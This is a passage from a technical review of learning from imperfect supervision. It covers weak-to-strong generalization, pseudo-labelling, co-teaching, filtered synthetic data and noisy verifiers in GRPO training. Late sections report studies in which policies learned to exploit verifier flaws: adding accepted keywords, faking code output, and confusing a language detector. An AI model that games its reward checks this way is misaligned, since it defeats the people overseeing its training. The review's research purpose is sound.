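The label source can also be a less capable model than the one that learns from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this arrangement at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on the results. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

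(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student with correct labels 90%, the share is one half.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Student reward models usually recovered only about 10%.

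The students were also copying mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have agreed with some wrong labels. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, so it was learning general patterns in the teacher's labels rather than memorising particular examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

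Larger students nevertheless copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues used this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, the median recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students the change was slightly harmful, as expected when the student's predictions are no better than the teacher's. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because the models had already been trained on a great deal of human text that implicitly contained the right answers.

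### When the student corrects and when it copies

Lang and colleagues argue that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. In their example, a teacher labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that uses a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences improves on the teacher's labels and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

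A student can also have knowledge that its teacher lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines such complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after learning from a teacher with 70%. In a simple case from Oh and colleagues' model, some examples have both an easy and a hard clue. The teacher labels them correctly from the easy clue, and the student learns from those labels what the hard clue means. The student can then classify examples with only the hard clue, which the teacher can't classify better than chance.

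*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected gain to its misfit, a measure of how far its predictions depart from the teacher's. Misfit helps only if the departures are improvements, which the theory suggests is more likely when the student approximates an average over possible teachers, because averaging tends to cancel the peculiarities of any one teacher.

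Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on the number of teacher labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear regression in which teacher and student are the same kind of model and both train to completion. The student beats the teacher only when the number of labels is in a middle range, because it has too little to learn from below that range and reproduces the teacher's noise above it.

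Oh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments with altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher with 500 labels, but more accurate by 2.4 points with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500 and 0.7 with 2,500. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points between runs, so these results only weakly support the pattern.

The gain can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied networks in which only the last layer learns. For one family of simple targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. The gain is smaller or disappears with other targets or stopping times.

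Another approach is to choose among the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is reliable. This is meant to catch confidently wrong labels, which do the most damage when the student's examples differ from the teacher's training examples.

Similarity between the student and teacher models makes correction harder. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses teachers that rely on features that merely tend to occur with the right answer, such as a snowy background in photographs of wolves. In this analysis, the student gains more when its features overlap less with the teacher's. A student that relies on the same background can learn the teacher's mistaken labels as easily as the correct ones.

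## When a filter learns to accept its own mistakes

A filter trained on the signal it screens can learn some of the signal's errors and then accept them as readily as correct items. Suppose 70 of a signal's 100 items are correct, and the filter accepts 90% of those, or 63. If the 30 wrong items are all random errors and 10% of them pass, the filter keeps 66 items, about 95% of them correct.

Now suppose that 20 of the 30 wrong items are shared errors, which the filter accepts at the same 90% rate as right items. It keeps 18 of these and one of the 10 random errors, so the kept set has 82 items and is only 77% right. Shared errors grow from 20% of the signal to 22% of the kept set. Errors the filter cannot detect make up a larger share of what remains because filtering removes the detectable ones.

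Further passes through the same filter hardly help. It accepts correct items and shared errors at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 70 to 20 and the kept set can never be more than 78% correct. The rejection rate is also misleading, because the worse filter makes the signal look cleaner by rejecting only 18 items in the second case, compared with 34 in the first.

A second filter helps if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct items, 10% of random errors and only 30% of the shared errors, and that its verdicts are otherwise independent of the first filter's. Then 91% of the items that pass both filters are correct. Consensus filtering relies on the same kind of independence between a label and a prediction.

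### How confirmation bias builds up

Pseudo-labelling can create shared errors even when every given label is right. In the usual arrangement, a network has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained image classifiers as follows:

1. The network trains for ten passes on the labelled images alone.
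2. It predicts class probabilities for each unlabelled image, and these become the image's pseudo-label.
3. It trains on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together.
4. After each pass, its new predictions replace the old pseudo-labels, and step 3 begins again.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a 60% chance of showing a dog. If the pseudo-label is just "dog", without the probability, the next update raises that 60% towards 100% and also raises the "dog" score of similar photographs. When the network next labels the images, it is more confident in its first mistake and may mislabel some of the similar photographs too, and the unlabelled data has no "cat" label to correct it.

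Arazo and colleagues kept the probabilities in their pseudo-labels, which weakens this effect. A pseudo-label of 60% matches the prediction it came from, so training on it does not change that prediction at first. But they also penalised uncertain predictions, which pushes the network towards its leading class whether that class is right or wrong. A second penalty, which assumed that all classes are equally common, stopped the network from putting every image in one class. Blind equalisers similarly rely on knowing how often each symbol occurs.

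The table shows their error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. During training, Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence.

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without safeguards | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images in each batch of 100 | 35.08% | 10.90% |
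| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both safeguards | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, the loop without safeguards probably did more harm than good. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images had an error rate of 43.64%, although that test used somewhat different settings. The average certainty of wrong predictions rose sharply during training without safeguards, as one would expect from confirmation bias.

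Without a minimum, a batch of 100 contained about one labelled image. Requiring at least 16 gave the existing labels more influence on each update and cut the mixup network's error from 32.10% to 13.68%. Too much repetition was also harmful, since a minimum of 64 raised the error to 19.40%. The result also depended on the network's design, and another common design still had an error rate of 29.50% with both safeguards and 500 labels.

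These networks are old and were trained from scratch, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies found the same pattern. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and found that the bias was worse with fewer labels. Extra pseudo-labels from a separate clustering step helped more when they were added early, before the network had trained for long on its own mistakes.

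Pretrained models start with better predictions but can still pass errors from one round to the next. *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Schröder and Heyer, 2024) guards against this by training a new model on the human labels alone before each period of self-training. This removes any damage from the previous period if the human labels are good. The paper also describes an earlier method, VERIPS, which keeps a pseudo-label only if a model trained without pseudo-labels predicts the same class. That model cannot have learned its mistakes from the loop, but it can make the same mistakes for other reasons.

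### Why confidence is not enough

A common safeguard is to train only on confident predictions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, write the training loss for an unlabelled item as

−log(probability of the predicted class), if confidence exceeds t, and 0 otherwise.

FixMatch, a widely used method, sets the threshold t at 0.95. The threshold turns the network's own confidence into a filter.

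Suppose 800 of 1,000 pseudo-labels are right. If half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones exceed the confidence threshold, the network keeps 400 right labels and 20 wrong ones, so 95% of the kept labels are right. If the network becomes overconfident after several rounds and 90% of both groups exceed the threshold, it keeps 720 right labels and 180 wrong ones. J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, has fallen from 0.4 to zero, and only 80% of the kept labels are right, the same as in the full set. Confirmation bias raises the network's confidence in wrong answers, which makes confidence less useful for telling right labels from wrong ones.

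The mathematics of threshold selection also assumes that a classifier makes its mistakes where the winning class has few votes. Under this assumption, *Multi-class Probabilistic Bounds for Self-learning* (Feofanov, Devijver and Amini, 2021) derives an upper limit on the error of a classifier that combines many votes, and uses it to choose a threshold in each round. A higher threshold gives fewer pseudo-labels but reduces the upper limit on their error. Computing the limit requires estimates of the true class probabilities, and the votes are a natural source for these. If many voters confidently make the same mistake, the method has no independent way to detect it.

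In practice, a network's confidence can carry very little information about which of its answers is right. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, whose values a program can check. When the network produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% it achieved by producing a single answer.

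Thresholds are most likely to fail when the initial predictions are poor. Wang and colleagues tested FixMatch on bird photographs, 15% of which were labeled. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels and the classifier both became less accurate.

A change in the data can have the same effect. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted image classifiers to new data, such as corrupted images, while the classifiers were in use. Self-training alone did much worse than a method that matched groups of new images to stored statistics for each class in the original data. Combining the two worked best. The stored statistics come from labelled images and do not drift with the pseudo-labels, though they can't confirm an individual prediction.

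### Networks that choose each other's training data

Another remedy is to have one network select the items that another learns from. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks on the same mislabelled images. In each batch, each network selects the items with the lowest loss, which are those where it assigns a high probability to the given label, and the other network trains on them.

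This relies on early learning, so both networks begin with all the data and gradually discard more of it as the risk of memorising wrong labels grows. If 45% of the labels are wrong, each network selects the best-fitting 55% of examples from the tenth pass onwards.

A network that selects its own training items may accept a wrong label because of a chance bias in its weights, then train on that label and strengthen the bias. In co-teaching, the mislabeled item is used to train a second network with different starting weights, which may not share the bias and may reject similar items when it selects. Han and colleagues offered this explanation as an intuition and left a proof for later work.

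The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two kinds of label noise. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Pair noise gives every mislabeled example in a class the label of the same other class, as when people confuse two similar breeds. The middle column shows results for MentorNet, used in a form that amounts to self-selection.

| Label noise | No selection | Self-selection | Co-teaching |
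|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.25% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| 50% symmetric | 48.87% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
| 45% pair | 49.50% | 58.14% | 72.62% |

Under symmetric noise, self-selection brought most of the gain, and the second network added less than 3 points. Under pair noise, the second network added 14.5 points. A likely reason is that the wrong labels in a class form a pattern under pair noise, and a single network can easily learn that pattern and then select the mislabeled examples. The second network helped less on CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, where accuracy was 31.99% with no selection, 31.60% with self-selection and 34.81% with co-teaching.

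Co-teaching also needs a good estimate of how much data to discard. In a test on handwritten digits with 45% pair noise, accuracy was 87.63% when the networks discarded a share of the data equal to the noise rate. It rose to 97.89% when they discarded 1.25 times that share, but fell to 69.47% at 1.5 times. Han and colleagues assumed the noise rate was known, and suggested estimating it from validation data when it isn't.

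In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection to co-teaching. The two networks train on the same data and differ mainly in their random starting weights. Yu and colleagues found that the difference between the networks' predictions shrank during training. Once the networks agree, exchanging items has little effect, and co-teaching becomes self-training with two copies.

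Their remedy, co-teaching+, keeps only the items on which the two networks predict different classes. Each network then selects low-loss items from this group for the other to train on. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, this raised average accuracy from 37.09% to 41.19% under 50% symmetric noise. Under 45% pair noise, accuracy fell slightly, from 27.41% to 26.54%, although the method helped with pair noise on some smaller datasets. Selecting items by disagreement alone, without the low-loss rule, gave only 22.61% accuracy under 50% symmetric noise, because many of the items on which networks disagree have wrong labels.

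Forced disagreement keeps the two networks different but adds no information about which labels are right. If both have learned the same mistake, they agree on it, so co-teaching+ leaves the item out of the update. This stops further training on the mistake but doesn't correct it.

### A caption writer and its filter

*BLIP* (2022) directly tests what happens when a filter and the model it screens share weights. Text that accompanies an image on the web often fails to describe it. The system therefore uses one model, the captioner, to write a new caption for each web image, and another, the filter, to judge whether the original text and the new caption each match the image. A new model then trains on the accepted pairs and on pairs that people annotated.

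BLIP's captioner and filter start from the same pretrained model. In the standard version, each then trains separately on COCO, a collection of images with human-written captions. In the comparison version, they share most of their weights during this training. The filter rejected 25% of captions when the weights were separate and 8% when they were shared. The BLIP paper attributes the difference mainly to confirmation bias, meaning that a filter that shares weights with the captioner is less likely to reject the captioner's mistakes.

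The paper calls these percentages "noise ratios", but they measure how many captions the filter rejected, not how many were wrong. A rejection rate can fall because the captions are better or because the filter is worse, as in the example of the 34 and 18 rejected items. The final model's performance is better evidence. Without new captions or filtering, it ranked a correct caption first for 78.4% of COCO images, compared with 79.8% with shared weights and 80.6% with separate weights. On NoCaps, a test of caption writing, the corresponding scores were 102.2, 103.5 and 105.1. Sharing weights therefore lost about a third of the gain on COCO and just over half on NoCaps. The differences are small, and sharing may also have made each component slightly worse at its own task.

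A second comparison shows why a low rejection rate is a poor target. The filter rejected 19% of captions when the captioner always looked for the most probable caption and 25% when the captioner chose words partly at random, yet the final model was better in the second case. The team suggested that the random captions were more varied and so gave the model more to learn.

Besides having separate weights, both components were protected by having learned from human captions. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) tried the same scheme without that clean data. The captioner was trained on filtered web pairs, and the filter was CLIP, an existing model that scores how well text matches an image. This version performed worse than the paper's own method for learning from noisy captions. The paper suggests that BLIP's scheme works best when clean captions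 from the target domain are available.

### One round of filtered synthetic data

The captioner's output trains a new model, which could in turn write captions for its successor. When models train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs, their quality can decline, which is called model collapse. Feng and colleagues asked when a filter prevents this decline in a single round.

In their theory, a generator assigns one of two labels to each item and is wrong with probability p. A filter keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong labels with probability ψ, which are its true and false positive rates. A simple linear classifier then trains on the kept labels. They proved that with unlimited data there is a sharp threshold at

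p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The new classifier agrees with the best possible one on every input if p is below p*, and gives the opposite answer on every input if p is above it. At the threshold, the kept set contains equal numbers of right and wrong labels, since (1−p)φ = pψ. Without a filter, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 0.5. A filter that accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 0.9.

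Even the filter with shared errors in the opening example has a p* of 0.59, well above its signal's error rate of 0.3. But this doesn't guarantee a perfect classifier. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that Feng and colleagues' theory treats the generator's errors as independent noise added to the labels. If the 20 shared errors instead make up an entire isolated subtype, the classifier has no correct labels from which to learn that subtype.

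Feng and colleagues' simulations also show that more data can make a biased filter more harmful. With one weak filter, a classifier trained on about 10,000 selected items did better than those trained on more. A plausible explanation is that extra data average out random errors but leave the filter's systematic errors in place.

They then tested the theory on the eigenvalue task. The generator had learned from 200,000 correct examples. A new network trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers was less accurate than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also used filters that accepted every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. The new network overtook the generator when p* reached about 0.65, when the filter still accepted just over half of the wrong answers. Read literally, the theorem would put the threshold near the generator's error rate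 of 0.8. The threshold may be lower because this task has many possible wrong answers, which need not outvote the right one as a single wrong label would. The filter's errors were random, so the experiment does not test shared errors.

A test on news summaries did use a real model as the filter. The generator was the language model Llama-2, trained on an eighth of the available human summaries. Feng and colleagues selected its summaries by their overlap with the human summaries, by the probability Llama-2 itself gave them, or by the probability Llama-3 gave them. Llama-3 was the better summariser, but selecting with it worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting with Llama-2 produced a model better than the generator.

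This complicates the case for a separate filter. Llama-3 was more independent of the generator, but independence helps only if the filter can also tell the generator's good outputs from its bad ones. The p* that Feng and colleagues measured was consistent with the results, but they needed the human summaries to calculate it. They suggest that Llama-2 did well because it selected articles that were easy to learn from. It chose from a large pool of new articles, so its selection changed the mix of articles as well as the quality of the summaries. On the eigenvalue task, where the network chose among answers to the same question, self-selection did not help.

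### Repeated filtering leads to the verifier's answer

Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds of training in linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients that connect inputs to a noisy output. The first model learns from real data. It then generates synthetic outputs, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model learns only from the accepted outputs.

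The verifier has its own approximate idea of the coefficients, which the theory represents as a centre and a radius. It accepts an output if

|output − centre's prediction| ≤ radius × size of the input + allowance for noise.

The radius sets how strict the verifier is. The verifier's bias is the distance from its centre to the true coefficients. The model and the person running the loop have access only to the yes-or-no verdicts, not to the centre.

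Those verdicts still carry information. If the model's estimate is below the centre, the verifier rejects more of the low outputs than of the high ones. This raises the average of the accepted outputs, so the next estimate moves towards the centre. Without a verifier, each round only adds sampling noise.

The first theorem covers one round, in which filtering multiplies the random error of a model trained on limited real data by a factor m below 1 along each direction. Enough synthetic data makes the new sampling noise negligible, so with an unbiased verifier and m = 0.7, the mean squared error falls to about 0.49 of its original value. A biased verifier also shifts the estimate, so the round helps only if the reduction in random error outweighs the error from that shift.

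The second theorem covers repeated rounds. For a model with d coefficients and noise variance σ², the average squared distance from the verifier's centre after k rounds is at most

ρ²ᵏ × (initial squared distance) + dσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ,

where ρ is a number below 1, the sum runs from j = 0 to k−1, and nⱼ is the number of accepted items per direction in round j. The first term vanishes as the rounds continue. The second also vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The model then converges to the verifier's centre, whether or not the centre is right. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but does not change the destination.

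A simplified example with one coefficient shows why the early results can mislead. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining distance to the centre.

| Round | Estimate, starting at 7 | Error | Estimate, starting at 9.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 1.05 | 10.23 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 10.61 | 0.61 |
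| 10 | 10.57 | 0.57 | 10.84 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 10.95 | 0.95 | 10.98 | 0.98 |

Both models improve at first, then overshoot the true value and get worse. The weaker model still ends up better than it started, while the stronger one ends up worse. Someone who looked only at the first three rounds would recommend continuing in both cases. The best time to stop depends on the true value, which the verifier's answers do not reveal.

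Yi and colleagues proved convergence for synthetic inputs that lie along fixed perpendicular directions, and simulations with random inputs gave similar results. The proof assumes that the true relation is linear and that the verifier's centre never changes. The evidence for neural networks is experimental.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. A separate network, the verifier, scored how real each image looked, and only the top 10% for each digit were used in the next round. The researchers measured quality by FID, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on those same 60,000 images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains,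 which stopped early or reversed. Without filtering, quality fell severely.

The strong verifier had therefore seen 120 times as many real images as the first generator, and its verdicts passed on some of that knowledge. The gains still levelled off, which Yi and colleagues attribute partly to the verifier being more likely to reject kinds of digit that were hard for the generator to draw. Such false negatives are also systematic errors, and repeated filtering can make the rejected kinds steadily rarer.

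They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the one-eighth of summaries that overlapped most with human ones. The model's score rose and then levelled off with filtering, but stayed near its starting level without it. Because this verifier used the human summaries, the experiment confirms the early gains but provides little evidence about a biased verifier.

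*Spend Wisely* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems with a reward model as the filter, performance rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of filtered data. When the amount grew from round to round, the trend was smoother and mostly upward, though performance still declined somewhat after very extensive training. The second theorem explains part of the difference. With a constant n items per direction, the noise term settles at about dσ²ρ/[(1−ρ²)n] instead of vanishing. More data would lower that level but would not remove the verifier's bias.

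In Yi and colleagues' theory the verifier stays fixed, whereas a self-trained filter learns from what it accepts. In the one-coefficient example, suppose the filter's centre and the model each move a fifth of the way towards the other in every round. If they start at 7 and 11, they converge on 9. The filter then no longer moves the model, and their agreement looks like success even though both are wrong by 1. They would have converged on 9 whatever the true value was.

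## How a filter's errors steer a model trained on its verdicts

When a filter and a model learn from each other, errors in one are hard to trace back to the other. Tracing them is easier if the filter stays fixed, because every change in the model then comes from the same source of verdicts. Rad and colleagues worked out how a model trained with GRPO changes in this case. They start with a single question, which the model answers either correctly or incorrectly.

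### How J sets the direction of learning

Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. A network does not store p directly but computes it from a score z, which can take any value, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training changes z, and the change in p follows in four steps:

1. Right answers earn J more reward on average than wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a right answer is J/σ higher than that of a wrong one.
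2. When the policy samples a wrong answer, the update changes z by η(1−p) times the answer's advantage, where η is the learning rate. For a right answer, the change is −ηp times the advantage.
3. Wrong answers make up a share p of the sample and right ones 1−p. Weighting the two changes by these shares gives an average change in z of −η(J/σ)p(1−p).
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which brings in the second factor of p(1−p).

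The result is

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1−p)².

As long as the policy gives some right and some wrong answers, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p, the share of wrong answers, tends to rise or fall. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the policy stops giving the right answers it used to give. If the policy never gives a right answer, p is 1 and stays there, because even a perfect verifier cannot reward an answer that the policy never produces.

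Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning, but that as long as J is positive, the policy ends up in the same place as it would with a perfect verifier. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

That estimate holds when half the answers are wrong, but σ also depends on the verifier's errors and on p. The equation gives the speed relative to a perfect verifier as J√(p(1−p))/σ. For a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, this is about a half when 50% of the answers are wrong, a third when 90% are wrong, and an eighth when 1% are wrong. The last mistakes therefore take the longest to remove. Late in training, each tenfold cut in the remaining mistakes takes about ten times as many steps as the one before if the verifier ever rejects right answers, and about three times as many if it never does.

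Real questions have several right approaches and many wrong ones. When the calculation is extended to include them, the sign of J still determines whether the share of right answers grows. But the policy also concentrates on whichever right approach was most common at the start, so even successful training makes its answers less varied.

### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests judged each program, and the researchers flipped some verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 updates with no KL penalty. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

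| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory, but the speed does not. According to the equation, a model at the starting accuracy should unlearn about 15 times more slowly at a J of −0.1 than it learns from a perfect verifier. In the experiment, the model lost 12.6 points at a J of −0.1 and gained only 8 with perfect verdicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write programs that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these no reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

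False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, and the equation can account for this through σ. At the start, 87% of the answers were wrong. A verifier with only false negatives then accepts about 4% of all answers, all of them correct, while one with only false positives accepts 74%, most of them wrong. J/σ is 1.56 with false negatives and 0.68 with false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives.

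Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to learning speeds late in training, but at that stage the model learns faster with the verifier that makes only false positives. According to the equation, false positives do more harm than false negatives while most answers are wrong, but less once most are right.

### Fixed budgets and KL penalties

In practice, training stops long before the end point in the equation. Every noisy run in the table finished below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to show where the runs would have ended up. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets a worse model even if the theory is right.

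The loss also varies between models in ways that J does not predict. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with a fixed KL penalty and a positive J, random errors make the policy settle at a strictly lower accuracy than it would without them. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, while the reward pushes it away. Errors weaken only the push, so the policy settles closer to the reference model.

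The size of this effect depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 1. The formula gives a final accuracy of 68% with a perfect verifier and 40% with one that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If β is 0.1, both accuracies are above 99.9%. Penalties in practice are commonly much weaker than β = 1, so a large loss of accuracy is more likely to come from the limited number of updates than from the shift in the end point.

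### Correcting the rewards for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, a simple formula removes the average error from the rewards:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J.

For the same verifier, which accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, just as they would with a perfect verifier.

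Used alone, the correction does nothing in GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes its shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes its rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. In that variant, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. This restores the average strength of the signal but does not help identify which verdicts are wrong.

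In tests on grade-school mathematics with random errors, a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50% lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 74.3% to 48.4%, and the correction raised it to 56.3%. With lighter noise, a Llama model trained with the correction did better than the same model trained on clean rewards, so the method may help for reasons other than removing errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate. They set aside 20% of the training questions, altered the right answers to half of them, and measured how often the reward model accepted the right and altered answers. One reward model accepted 2% of the altered answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. Gains on programming problems were at most 1.5 points. The set-aside questions provide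 a small outside check on the reward model. But an altered right answer may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistake, so the estimated false positive rate could be too low.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

The calculation and the correction both treat errors as random. Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by adding each kind to an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often each model then answered new questions correctly. Two of the verifiers accepted any answer that contained a particular keyword.

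| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts a keyword found in sound answers | 64.3% | 54.3% |
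| Accepts a keyword tied to a failing method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's result only slightly but lowered OLMo's by up to 13.5 points within the fixed budget. The models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected, and the rejections then stopped slowing them down. The systematic false positives did far more damage, and the two keywords had very different effects.

With one keyword, the models added the word and otherwise solved the sum as usual. Soon the verifier accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, so most groups had no differences in reward and learning stalled. The other keyword appeared when the model used a method of writing code and then making up its output. Rewarding the word reinforced that method, and Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%, while the same model trained with a perfect verifier rose to 85.6%.

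### Why discoverability matters more than frequency

To predict which errors lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. A negative value means these answers are worse than average. The researchers then trained OLMo repeatedly, each time with a different three-word phrase that the verifier always accepted. Four of the runs show the pattern.

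| Initial answers containing the phrase | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that accompanied bad answers caused collapse. A rarer one with almost the same conditional advantage faded because better answers were also earning rewards and displaced it. Phrases that accompanied good answers spread with those answers, even when the phrases were rare at first, and training then stalled.

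To steer the policy, an error must also earn more reward than solving the problem. When the verifier accepted the harmful keyword only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose answers with the keyword are always wrong, and the verifier accepts a share h of them but judges all other answers correctly. Answers with the keyword then earn an average reward of h, and other answers earn an average reward equal to their accuracy. The keyword always earns more if h is 1, but if h is 0.5 it earns less once the other answers are right more than half the time. When the verifier accepted the keyword 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about step 100, which fits this account.

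The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how its errors will affect training. An instruction-tuned model never produced the harmful keyword, so its false positive rate stayed at zero and it learned normally from the same faulty verifier. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true value. The verifier then made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the errors pushed every estimate in the same direction.

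A high false negative rate can be equally misleading. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it accepted almost nothing and J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay.

These experiments used one simple task and errors the researchers designed. The same patterns appeared in repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Real verifiers may contain false positives that a policy does not find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of incomplete unit tests in which wrongly accepted programs inflated the training reward. Those programs did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

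### Wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes

A verifier that compares answers with a reference is only as reliable as the reference. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies references that repeat the policy's own mistakes, which are shared errors in the sense used earlier.

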